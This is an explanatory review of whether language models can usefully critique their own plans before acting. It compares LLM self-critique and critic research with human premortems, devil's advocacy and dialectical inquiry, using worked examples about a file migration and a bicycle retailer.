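# Can Language Models Usefully Generate Failure Hypotheses About Their Own Plans?

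## What a failure hypothesis is and when it is useful

A failure hypothesis is a specific statement of how and why a plan could fail, made before anyone carries out the plan. Managers have collected such statements for decades, in exercises like the premortem and devil's advocacy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write plans too. They often carry out these plans as agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions, runs them through software tools and reads the results. Before the model acts, a developer can ask it how its plan might fail. Asking takes little effort, but researchers disagree about whether the answers make plans better.

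Suppose a company tells an agent to move its files from an old server to a new one. The agent plans five steps: list the files, copy them overnight, check that both servers hold the same number of files, switch the staff to the new server, and delete the originals. If someone asks a model for possible problems, its answer may be that some data could get lost in the transfer. That is true of almost any transfer, and it gives no reason to change this plan.

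A failure hypothesis would go more like this. Some staff work late, so they will edit files that the agent has already copied. The count in step three will still match, because editing a file doesn't change the number of files. Step five will then delete the only up-to-date versions. An early sign would be any file on the old server with a modification time later than the start of the copy.

This answer names a cause, a step and an early sign. The cause suggests a repair, such as blocking edits overnight or copying the changed files again before the switch. The step shows how long the agent has to act. The early sign makes the hypothesis testable, since the agent can check the modification times before it deletes anything.

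The fault is also a latent failure, meaning that every step still runs but the result is spoiled later. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of plans that language models write for execution, counts immediate, latent and irreversible failures separately. Irreversible failures were the rarest, but plans from GPT-5.4 still contained 0.55 of them on average.

Irreversible steps are the main reason to criticise a plan early. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, point out that an agent which reflects only after acting learns too late that it has deleted an important file. Failed attempts also clutter its memory and use up computation. But an early critic has no results to examine. Wang and colleagues warn that "aimless critique" can add risks, including invented problems, and they give their critic a list of errors from past runs.

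*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) recommends critique for irreversible or expensive decisions but says it may be overkill for low-stakes rewriting. This is advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the file move, where the agent can easily repeat the copying but cannot undo the deletion.

### Finding faults, judging them and revising the plan

People tend to use "critique" for three different jobs: finding possible faults, judging which of them are real, and revising the plan. A model can be good at one and bad at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures whether a model detects that its answer contains an error, locates the error, and corrects it. GPT-3.5 had a detection rate of 82% and a Claude model only 10%, yet the two corrected their errors at almost the same rate, 1.6 to 1.7 times that of DeepSeek, the stronger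 model. These models are old, and the exact figures probably don't carry over to current ones.

Locating an error may be the harder part. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, treats this as the limiting factor because models can repair an error once someone shows them where it is but cannot reliably find it themselves.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could also label a plan correctly as valid or invalid but give the wrong reason. If a plan could not run, the model had to name the first action that would fail and the conditions that action lacked. If the plan ran but missed its goal, the model had to name the unmet goals. A correct label with a wrong reason is not much use as a failure hypothesis, because a planner that acts on it will repair the wrong step.

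When possible defects are easy to find, much of the work is judging whether they are real. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, in which some agents proposed defects and others tried to disprove them. The review rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Without such a filter, whoever reads the reports has to weed out the false ones. Agarwal cites the software project curl, which permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

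In the file move, a model that looks for faults might suggest that the new server will run out of space. Someone then has to check how much space is free. If there is plenty and nobody checks, the agent may compress the folders unnecessarily and lose the access permissions, breaking a step that was fine.

### Human methods and model set-ups

In a premortem, the planners assume that their plan has already failed and write down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with the usual session, in which a team discusses what might go wrong. After the premortem, the project manager reviews the team's list to strengthen the plan. Klein adds that the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. Loweimi and colleagues turn the method into a prompt in which the model writes the story of the failure with its early warning signs, then names the most likely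 failure and the most dangerous one.

In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to argue against a plan. That person doesn't have to offer an alternative or, by Macmillan's textbook definition, sincerely hold the objections. In dialectical inquiry, the group debates the plan and a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed this method to expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of these techniques since then.

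The planner is the model that writes the plan. In self-critique, the same model criticises that plan with no outside information. A critic is a separate model, or a separately trained copy, that looks for faults in the planner's work. A checker, which many papers call a sound verifier, is a program or test that correctly decides whether a plan works. One example is VAL, a program that works through a plan to see whether it reaches the goal. VAL requires a formal description of each action, including its preconditions and effects, and few companies have such a description for their file servers.

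### Recall, precision and the two meanings of "false positive"

A critic's recall is the share of real faults it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. A critic that objects to everything has perfect recall and poor precision, but higher precision doesn't have to mean lower recall. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests agents that search apps for defects the researchers planted. Anthropic's model Opus filed 383 reports in a simple software harness and 237 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its recall and precision were both higher in Claude Code.

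Measuring precision requires knowing which reported faults are real, and a list of planted defects won't contain all of them. *GUITAR-Bench* therefore audits 20 reports per agent that match no planted defect, to separate false reports from defects the apps already had.

The term "false positive" usually means opposite things in planning and bug-finding research. In planning, a "positive" is usually a valid plan, so a false positive is a bad plan that the critic approves. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) uses the term this way. In bug-finding, a positive is a reported bug, so a false positive is a report of a bug that doesn't exist. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 328 of 433 alarms collected from a code-scanning tool at the Chinese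 company Tencent were false positives in this sense. Some planning papers differ from the usual planning definition, as *PreFlect* appears to use the bug-finding meaning.

The terms "missed failure" and "false alarm" avoid the problem:

| | Critic passes the plan | Critic flags the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | Correct pass (planning: true positive; bug-finding: true negative) | False alarm (planning: false negative; bug-finding: false positive) |
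| Plan will fail | Missed failure (planning: false positive; bug-finding: false negative) | Caught failure (planning: true negative; bug-finding: true positive) |

"Recall" and "precision" flip as well. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 100 plans for stacking blocks, it produced 54 correct passes, 1 false alarm, 38 missed failures and 7 caught failures. Counting faults, its recall was 7 out of 45, or 16%, and its precision 7 out of 8, or 88%. Counting valid plans as the positives, recall was 98% and precision 59%. (The 16% is probably harsh on GPT-4. The counts cover only the final plan for each problem, and the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved one, so plans that it had rejected earlier are missing.)

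*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports high recall and lower precision, meaning that its critic seldom rejects a good plan but more often accepts a bad one. Readers used to bug-finding would assume that the critic seldom accepts a bad plan but more often rejects a good one.

### Why a critic that finds more faults can do less good

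Suppose that 60 of 100 plans are sound and the other 40 will fail. Critic A is selective, while critic B flags most plans. Whichever critic is used, the planner revises every plan it flags. These revisions fix half of the flagged bad plans and break a fifth of the flagged sound ones.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans flagged, out of 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Sound plans flagged, out of 60 | 6 | 45 |
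| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 80% | 44% |
| Bad plans repaired | 12 | 18 |
| Sound plans broken | 1.2 | 9 |
| Sound plans at the end | 70.8 | 69 |

With no critic, 60 plans would be sound, and both critics improve on that. But B results in fewer sound plans than A, even though it finds 50% more bad plans.

The reason is B's extra flags. Let *r* be the share of flagged bad plans that revision repairs, *b* the share of flagged sound plans that it breaks, and *p* the precision of a batch of flags. Revising the batch helps on average only if *rp* is greater than *b*(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed *b*/(*r* + *b*). If *r* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the threshold is about 29%. The overall precision of B's flags is well above this threshold. But B flags 12 more bad plans and 39 more sound ones than A does, so the precision of the additional flags is only 24%, and revising those plans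 breaks more of them than it repairs.

The ranking depends heavily on the reviser. If revision broke fewer than about 15% of the sound plans it touched, B would rank higher. So to judge whether a critic's criticism is worth having, one needs to know what happens to a sound plan when the critic wrongly objects to it, as well as the critic's recall and precision.

Measured rates vary a lot. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives two rates to track: how often wrong answers become correct and how often correct answers become wrong, each as a share of all answers and not just the flagged ones. Critic A's rates would be 12% and 1.2%. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. When a correct answer became wrong, the main cause in 69.6% of cases was that the model had criticised something that wasn't a mistake.

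*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. It used a small detector that reads a model's internal activity to flag suspect steps in its arithmetic. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best prompts, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. When a model revises this way, false alarms do little harm, but most correct flags don't lead to a fix. Both results concern answers to questions, and results for plans may differ.

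A high rate of revision does not mean that the criticism is good. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of advice to a web-browsing agent. Forecasts of the whole remaining task made the agent change its intended action most often, at 24.6% of steps, but it succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without advice.

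The 100-plan count weights all failures equally, but some are worse than others. A lets 16 bad plans through and B only 4. If a missed failure means deleting the only current copy of the company's accounts, B may well be the better critic, as long as a person checks its flags before anything changes. That person would have to review 81 plans instead of the 30 that A flags. Du and colleagues found that developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. At that pace, B's flags would take 13.5 to 27 hours to review, and A's would take 5 to 10.

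### Three views on where the criticism should come from

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a planner can find and repair faults in its own plans without outside information if it is instructed to verify each action in turn. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University argue that models are good at proposing plans, but that only sound external checkers can guarantee that those plans are correct. Wang, Ding and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Amazon's cloud division use a separately trained critic that produces feedback only when it predicts a failure.

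## What premortems do for human planners

A premortem begins once the leader has briefed the team on the plan. The rest of Klein's procedure goes like this:

1. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, each person works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to bring up.
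3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
4. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Everyone writes before anyone talks, so the first speaker can't set the subject for the rest. The project manager, who usually has the most invested in the plan, also has to criticise it first, which presumably makes it easier for junior people to criticise it too.

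The reasons people give for an imagined failure can be quite specific. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive said that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency, whose new policies had weakened the business case. At a different organisation, a senior executive said the team had run out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the plan to fit the review.

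### Two explanations of why it might work

Klein gives two reasons why this should work better than asking a team what might go wrong. The first is that it makes people imagine a cause of failure. Someone asked what might go wrong can reply that nothing much will, but that reply no longer makes sense once the leader has said the project failed. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it.

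The other explanation is that premortems make people more candid. Klein thinks that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness keep quiet during planning. In one of his examples, a team was preparing new algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field. It would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The algorithm's developers had already built a shortcut that solved the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention it. In this case, the premortem gave people an occasion to share what they already knew, rather than helping them imagine the failure.

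McDermott (2023) describes the same reluctance in a class that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. In a premortem some twenty years earlier, McDermott had felt the opposite pressure, to earn a place in the room by saying something insightful. A premortem may therefore work partly by making people look competent for finding serious faults, which would make them a nuisance in an ordinary meeting. Devil's advocacy also gives permission to find fault, but only to one person.

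If premortems work by helping people imagine failure, they should help someone who plans alone, but if they work by encouraging candour, they should help mainly in groups whose members have something to lose by speaking. A prompt can easily tell a language model to assume its plan has failed, but the model doesn't risk offending a manager when it criticises that plan, so a premortem may not help it if the benefit comes from candour.

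### Where the 30% figure comes from

To support the first explanation, Klein writes that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins writes in *The premortem* that participants in that study produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had definitely occurred than when they considered that it might occur. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so they could not have found that more of them were correct.

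The figure changed further as others repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, which used a written premortem at a community health centre, gives it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education mistakenly turns the gain into a probability, saying that people have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" when they imagine that an event has already occurred.

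The 1989 result is compatible with a premortem either raising or lowering the precision of a list of risks. Suppose someone who is asked what might go wrong lists ten reasons, four of which are real risks, and a premortem adds three more. If all three are real, precision rises from 40% to 54%, and recall rises too. If none of them is, precision falls to 31% and recall doesn't change.

Collins attributes the extra reasons people generate in prospective hindsight to treating the event as certain, although people often describe the technique as mental time travel. Certainty and the shift in time are hard to separate in a real premortem, because the leader makes the failure certain by placing it in the past. But if certainty produces the extra reasons, then "this plan will fail, explain why" should work about as well as an elaborate story set a year from now.

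Comparing a premortem with another exercise that directs attention to bad outcomes is a better test of the assumption of failure than comparing it with no exercise, since almost any request for problems will produce some. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 members of university organisations used either a premortem or a worst-case exercise to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In a further experiment there, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, alone or in groups, and the premortem did produce more reasons.

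Perhaps the premortem helps more when people don't know the plan well. Someone who helped write a plan may already have worries that either exercise will bring out. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons in the premortem than in the worst-case exercise, but the researchers' counts can't show which kinds were more often right.

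### Effects on confidence

Other experiments measured how a premortem changes people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

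Planners are often overconfident, so a fall in confidence is often an improvement, but that depends on how good the plan is. If the lockdown plan was sound, the students who lost the most confidence in it ended up with the least accurate view of it. The later rise in confidence may also be unwarranted, because people can feel better about a plan after adding repairs that wouldn't work.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether it matters that the imagined outcome is a failure. They gave 53 students a scenario about a security breach at their university, which required them to change their email password within five days. One group imagined that the plan had failed catastrophically and gave reasons. Another did the same for a success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, and the effect was large (*d*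 = 0.81). Only the premortem group differed from the control group. So explaining an outcome that one takes as certain lowers confidence only if the outcome is bad.

Keysor and colleagues' second experiment compared individual premortems with group premortems among 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence or in how well people felt they understood the plan. (The F of 0.85 and p of 0.772 printed for confidence don't match, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither would be significant.) If premortems helped mainly by giving people permission to speak, one might expect groups to gain more. The experiment is a weak test of this, because students discussing a password change have little reason to keep quiet and 43 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure led to "better idea generation", but they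 measured only confidence and understanding, and left the analysis of reasons and solutions to later studies.

Thinking about failure may also fail to change people's forecasts. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described pessimistic scenarios for finishing a task but disregarded them when predicting how long it would take. A project team could likewise list many causes of delay without changing its deadline.

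### Whether premortems find real risks

The best evidence on real risks comes from an experiment in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Collins describes in some detail. A "black swan" here is a catastrophic risk that is very hard to predict. Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

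A panel of senior faculty members judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They scored risks for creativity and plausibility, and changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both of its scales. Since the scenario came from a historical case, the panel could also check which teams had named the risks that the original planners missed. The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended more effective changes and were better at naming those missed risks.

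That last comparison comes close to measuring the kind of recall that matters for failure hypotheses, because it was already known from history which risks were real. Neither the confidence experiments nor the study by Mitchell and colleagues included a similar comparison.

It is still one study of one scenario. Members of a team influence each other's answers, so 101 participants in between 17 and 25 teams is a small sample. Plausibility is only a proxy for truth, and matching a team's list against the known surprises shows how many the team caught but not how many of its other worries were false alarms. In summarizing the results, Gallop claims only that the premortem was superior to brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

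The experiment also can't show why the premortem teams did better. Observers recorded how often team members raised new risks, built on each other's ideas, offered different perspectives and criticised ideas. The researchers credited the premortem with bringing out differing perspectives and reducing "deliberate ignorance", which fits the candour explanation. But the premortem teams also assumed that the plan had failed, which may have helped too.

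Field experience also supports premortems, though with weaker controls. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy facilities, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The review team strongly favoured the technique for drawing out risks. The review complements the student experiments because it covers real projects with real stakes. But the facility had singled out the premortem as a success before the review began, and without a randomly chosen comparison group, it is hard to know what the same staff would have found by other means.

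### Whether plans get better

A more direct test is to let people carry out their plans and count what goes wrong. *Premortem light* (2016) did this with 48 cadets from Michigan Tech's officer-training programme. Small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a short premortem for three of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other three. With the premortem, the teams had better plans, made significantly fewer errors and got stuck on one approach less often. The course took no longer overall.

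This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use premortems, because errors on a course are harder to dispute than ratings of a plan. Each team was also compared with itself, so a few unusually capable teams can't account for the difference. But the challenges were short and physical, and the cadets quickly saw whether a plan was working. A company that moves its files or launches a product may wait months for the same feedback.

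*Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) also measured performance, but it tested an "event preview" instead of a premortem. In a preview, a team discusses what it expects, what result it wants, what could help, what could get in the way and what it will do. In the experiment, 119 three-person teams solved as many puzzles as they could in a fixed time, with or without a preview. The paper concludes that the preview is a promising way to improve performance and communication. The result suggests that a team may not need to dwell on failure to prepare well, since only one of the five questions is about obstacles. But the comparison teams held no preview of any kind, so a premortem might have worked just as well.

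*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long project. Each team ran a premortem early on, listing an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams scaled back their designs. All ten teams ran a premortem, so there was no comparison group, and they might have cut even less without it. Still, a team can identify a likely cause of failure and write down a remedy without changing its plan.

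Some planners are too cautious. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that participants may use a premortem to water down a strategy, or may prolong the exercise in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They note that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. They also worry that the results will leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy, so they have held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may protect candour, but it leaves nobody with a list to check when early signs of trouble appear.

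### Blaming failure on outside causes

The largest set of experiments is also the least favourable to premortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results. In the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. The researchers paid people according to their results in every study except the one on health.

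After making a prediction or setting a goal, people in the premortem condition imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined doing well, or a "preflection", in which they imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Some did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating their prediction. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were.

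The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade, as its supporters would expect. But those who imagined failing also put more of the blame on causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They did no more than the others to improve their results.

The main studies had roughly 200 to 300 people per condition, so this lack of a difference is more informative than the null results from samples of 40 or 70. It also suggests why lower confidence isn't enough, since someone who expects to fail because of bad luck has no particular reason to work harder. In the file move example, a planner who blames the imagined failure on a power cut has less reason to recheck step three, where the flaw is.

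Two things limit what the blame result shows. Luck and injuries do cause basketball and football predictions to fail, so some of the outside causes may have been correct. People who imagine success may also give themselves too much credit, which would widen the contrast with the preparade. Identifying outside causes can also be useful. The retiring chief executive and the government agency in Klein's examples were beyond the team's control, but a manager could still respond by finding a second sponsor or a business case that didn't depend on the policy.

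The finding about action is harder to dismiss, but a defender of premortems could reply that Gandhi and colleagues tested the assumption of failure without the rest of Klein's procedure. Their participants worked alone on their own goals, so they didn't have to raise doubts in front of colleagues, and no colleague could challenge them for blaming bad luck. No project manager reviewed the reasons afterwards to look for ways to fix the plan. In Gallop's experiment, by contrast, every team had to recommend changes to the plan, and the premortem teams recommended better ones. Requiring a revision may matter as much as the premortem itself, though none of these experiments varied the two separately.

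## Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and sincere dissent in human groups

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both require someone to oppose the plan and the planners to then decide what to change. Researchers have mostly compared groups that use these methods with groups that talk until they agree, or with people who receive one expert's plan and no criticism of it.

### How the two methods run on one plan

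A bicycle maker, for example, might plan to close its twelve shops and sell only online. This plan assumes that people will buy a bicycle without riding it first, that delivery will cost less than the shops' rent, and that few customers will return their bicycles.

*Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes a typical way to run each method. For devil's advocacy, the company splits its team into planners and critics. The planners write the plan and list its assumptions without the critics, who then look for faults. The critics might object that people who spend $3,000 on a bicycle want to ride it first, and that each return will wipe out the profit on two sales. The planners decide which objections are valid and revise the plan, perhaps by keeping three shops for test rides. The exchange continues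 until both sides accept the plan.

In dialectical inquiry, the opposing side develops a rival plan instead of looking for faults. It receives the opposite assumptions and works out what the company should do if they are true. If people insist on a test ride and often return what they buy online, the company should perhaps keep its shops, offer repairs in them and sell fewer models. The two sides debate their plans at length, and then the whole team tries to agree on which assumptions to believe and what strategy follows from them.

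Mason first tried this at a company whose top executives had split into two camps. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) reports that Mason took the company's ordinary operating figures and showed that every one could support either side's plan. The executives were arguing about assumptions, though they thought they were arguing about the data. At the bicycle maker, falling shop sales could similarly mean that customers prefer to buy online or that the shops stock the wrong models.

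Richard Cosier, who ran many of the early experiments, pointed out that only dialectical inquiry needs a counter-plan. A good counter-plan can take as much work as the original, and a poor one may make the original look better than it is. The two plans may also share an assumption that a debate between them never questions. Both bicycle plans, for example, assume that demand for new bicycles will hold up, which a devil's advocate can challenge. But if the critics convince everyone that online sales will fail, devil's advocacy leaves the company with no plan, while dialectical inquiry has already produced another one.

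Devil's advocacy is the more direct way to get failure hypotheses, because it produces a list of faults. A counter-plan only implies them.

### Comparisons with groups that seek consensus

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Members of a consensus group exchange ideas freely and look for a solution they can all accept. Judges who taught or researched management rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that groups using either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy scored higher than consensus groups on both ratings. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to the surface.

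*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar comparison with middle managers involved in strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again produced significantly better decisions than consensus, but this time they did not differ from each other. As the managers gained experience with their method, they made better decisions in less time.

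The conflict methods may work partly because they make better use of what each member can do. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Simko adds that the conflict groups also beat their best member. That is a much harder test, since a group can beat its average member just by adopting the best member's answer.

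The MBA students in consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision. The middle managers who used a conflict method also accepted their decisions less. Lower acceptance can matter because the people who make a plan often have to carry it out, and a slightly better plan may do worse if half the team doesn't believe in it. But lower acceptance, like lower confidence after a premortem, may be justified, and researchers can't distinguish justified doubt from resentment with a questionnaire.

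Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, separates disagreement about ideas, which tends to improve decisions, from personal friction, which makes people less committed to the decisions. Because the two usually rise together, Roberto recommends consensus for routine decisions and the conflict methods for ambiguous ones. Simko tested dialectical exchange, which aims to produce disagreement with less friction by having each side present the other side's recommendations. Groups using it performed about as well as groups using ordinary dialectical inquiry and reported significantly less conflict.

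The conflict methods' advantage over consensus isn't consistent across measures. Among the studies of computer-supported meetings that Tung and Quaddus review, one found that the conflict methods led to more valid assumptions, while another found better recommendations but no difference in assumptions. In one of these studies, members of the conflict groups were more satisfied with the process than members of consensus groups, the reverse of the MBA result. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* found no significant difference in decision quality, commitment or either type of conflict. But it had only 12 groups of undergraduates for three methods, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

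The type of task may matter too. Tung and Quaddus cite an experiment by Murrell and colleagues (1993), in which high-conflict methods such as devil's advocacy helped groups on tasks where just one member needs to find the right answer, but hurt them on tasks where the result is the sum of everyone's contributions. Finding a fatal flaw in a plan seems closer to the first kind, since only one person needs to spot it.

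### Comparisons with an expert's advice

Cosier asked whether criticism improves on a single expert's plan. In one experiment that Simko describes, 108 business students managed a simulated shop, choosing prices, products, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counter-plan, while a control group received nothing. Students who received the critique earned higher profits than those who received the plan alone or with a counter-plan in all three simulated markets, and higher profits than the control group in two.

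Cosier and Aplin (1980, *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*) gave a case to 32 planners at the charity United Way of America. Those in the dialectical inquiry condition generally wrote worse reports than the others, and Simko notes that the judges found their plans too risk-averse.

Supporters of dialectical inquiry had a good reply, because the planners had worked alone from papers sent by post and the students with the simulated shop had held no debate either. Mitroff, who developed the method with Mason, saw it as a way for people with a stake in the outcome to learn through heated argument, which Cosier's experiments left out. In the research that Fjermestad reviews, case and field studies tend to support dialectical inquiry, while experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad suggests that leadership may be a missing factor, because managers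 took part in the field studies but not in the experiments. But field studies such as Mason's cannot show how the company would have done without the debate.

Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute with meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments statistically. He published *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* in 1989 and a further meta-analysis in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* in 1990. The 1990 analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than unopposed expert advice, and that neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry worked better than the other. It did not show that dialectical inquiry worked better than unopposed expert advice on ill-structured tasks, which include most business strategy and require people to first work out what the problem is.

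These findings can all be true, even though they may look inconsistent. If devil's advocacy is moderately better than expert advice and dialectical inquiry is only slightly better than it, the experiments might detect the moderate gain but miss both the slight one and the difference between the two methods.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that individuals made better judgements after exposure to a devil's advocate. Someone who reads a critique alone has no colleagues to offend, so candour can't explain this benefit, and the content of the criticism must explain some of it. That is more encouraging for language models than the premortem results, which may owe more to candour.

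Other experiments don't clearly show which of the two methods is better. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, studied groups that met in person or by computer. According to Tung and Quaddus, the devil's advocacy groups considered more solutions and chose a better one than the dialectical inquiry groups. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer, whereas in the MBA experiment dialectical inquiry did better on assumptions. In business games run by Chanin and Shapiro, groups using forms of dialectical inquiry did better than groups using devil's advocacy. With results this mixed, it is reasonable to choose devil's advocacy for convenience, because nobody has to write a counter-plan.

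### Whether the critic has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that devil's advocacy is much weaker than real disagreement because the group knows the advocate may not believe the objections. In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned advocates with authentic dissenters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant considered a case about compensation and saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members, though the researchers had written them in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation. A further member, person B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. When B dissented, participants believed either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter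 had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of the discussion or the case.

The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they already held, while authentic dissent was more likely to make them think in new directions. Since the arguments were identical, the difference must have come from what people believed about the person making them. This is a problem for using devil's advocacy to improve a plan, because planners who answer every objection with a new defence may end up more confident in a plan they haven't changed.

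The other experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, not just their thoughts. People either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. The authentic dissenter did better than the advocate in all three conditions. Being assigned to argue for a position therefore seems to weaken the effect of dissent, even when everyone knows that the advocate believes it.

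Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* gives a different reason, that advocates often don't press their case hard because they have little to gain from it. Lack of effort can't explain the compensation experiment, where the arguments never changed, but it could weaken devil's advocacy further in a real meeting.

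All of this is consistent with Schwenk, since a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than a real opponent. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested both kinds of opposition with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how far each group sought out information that supported its favourite option. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

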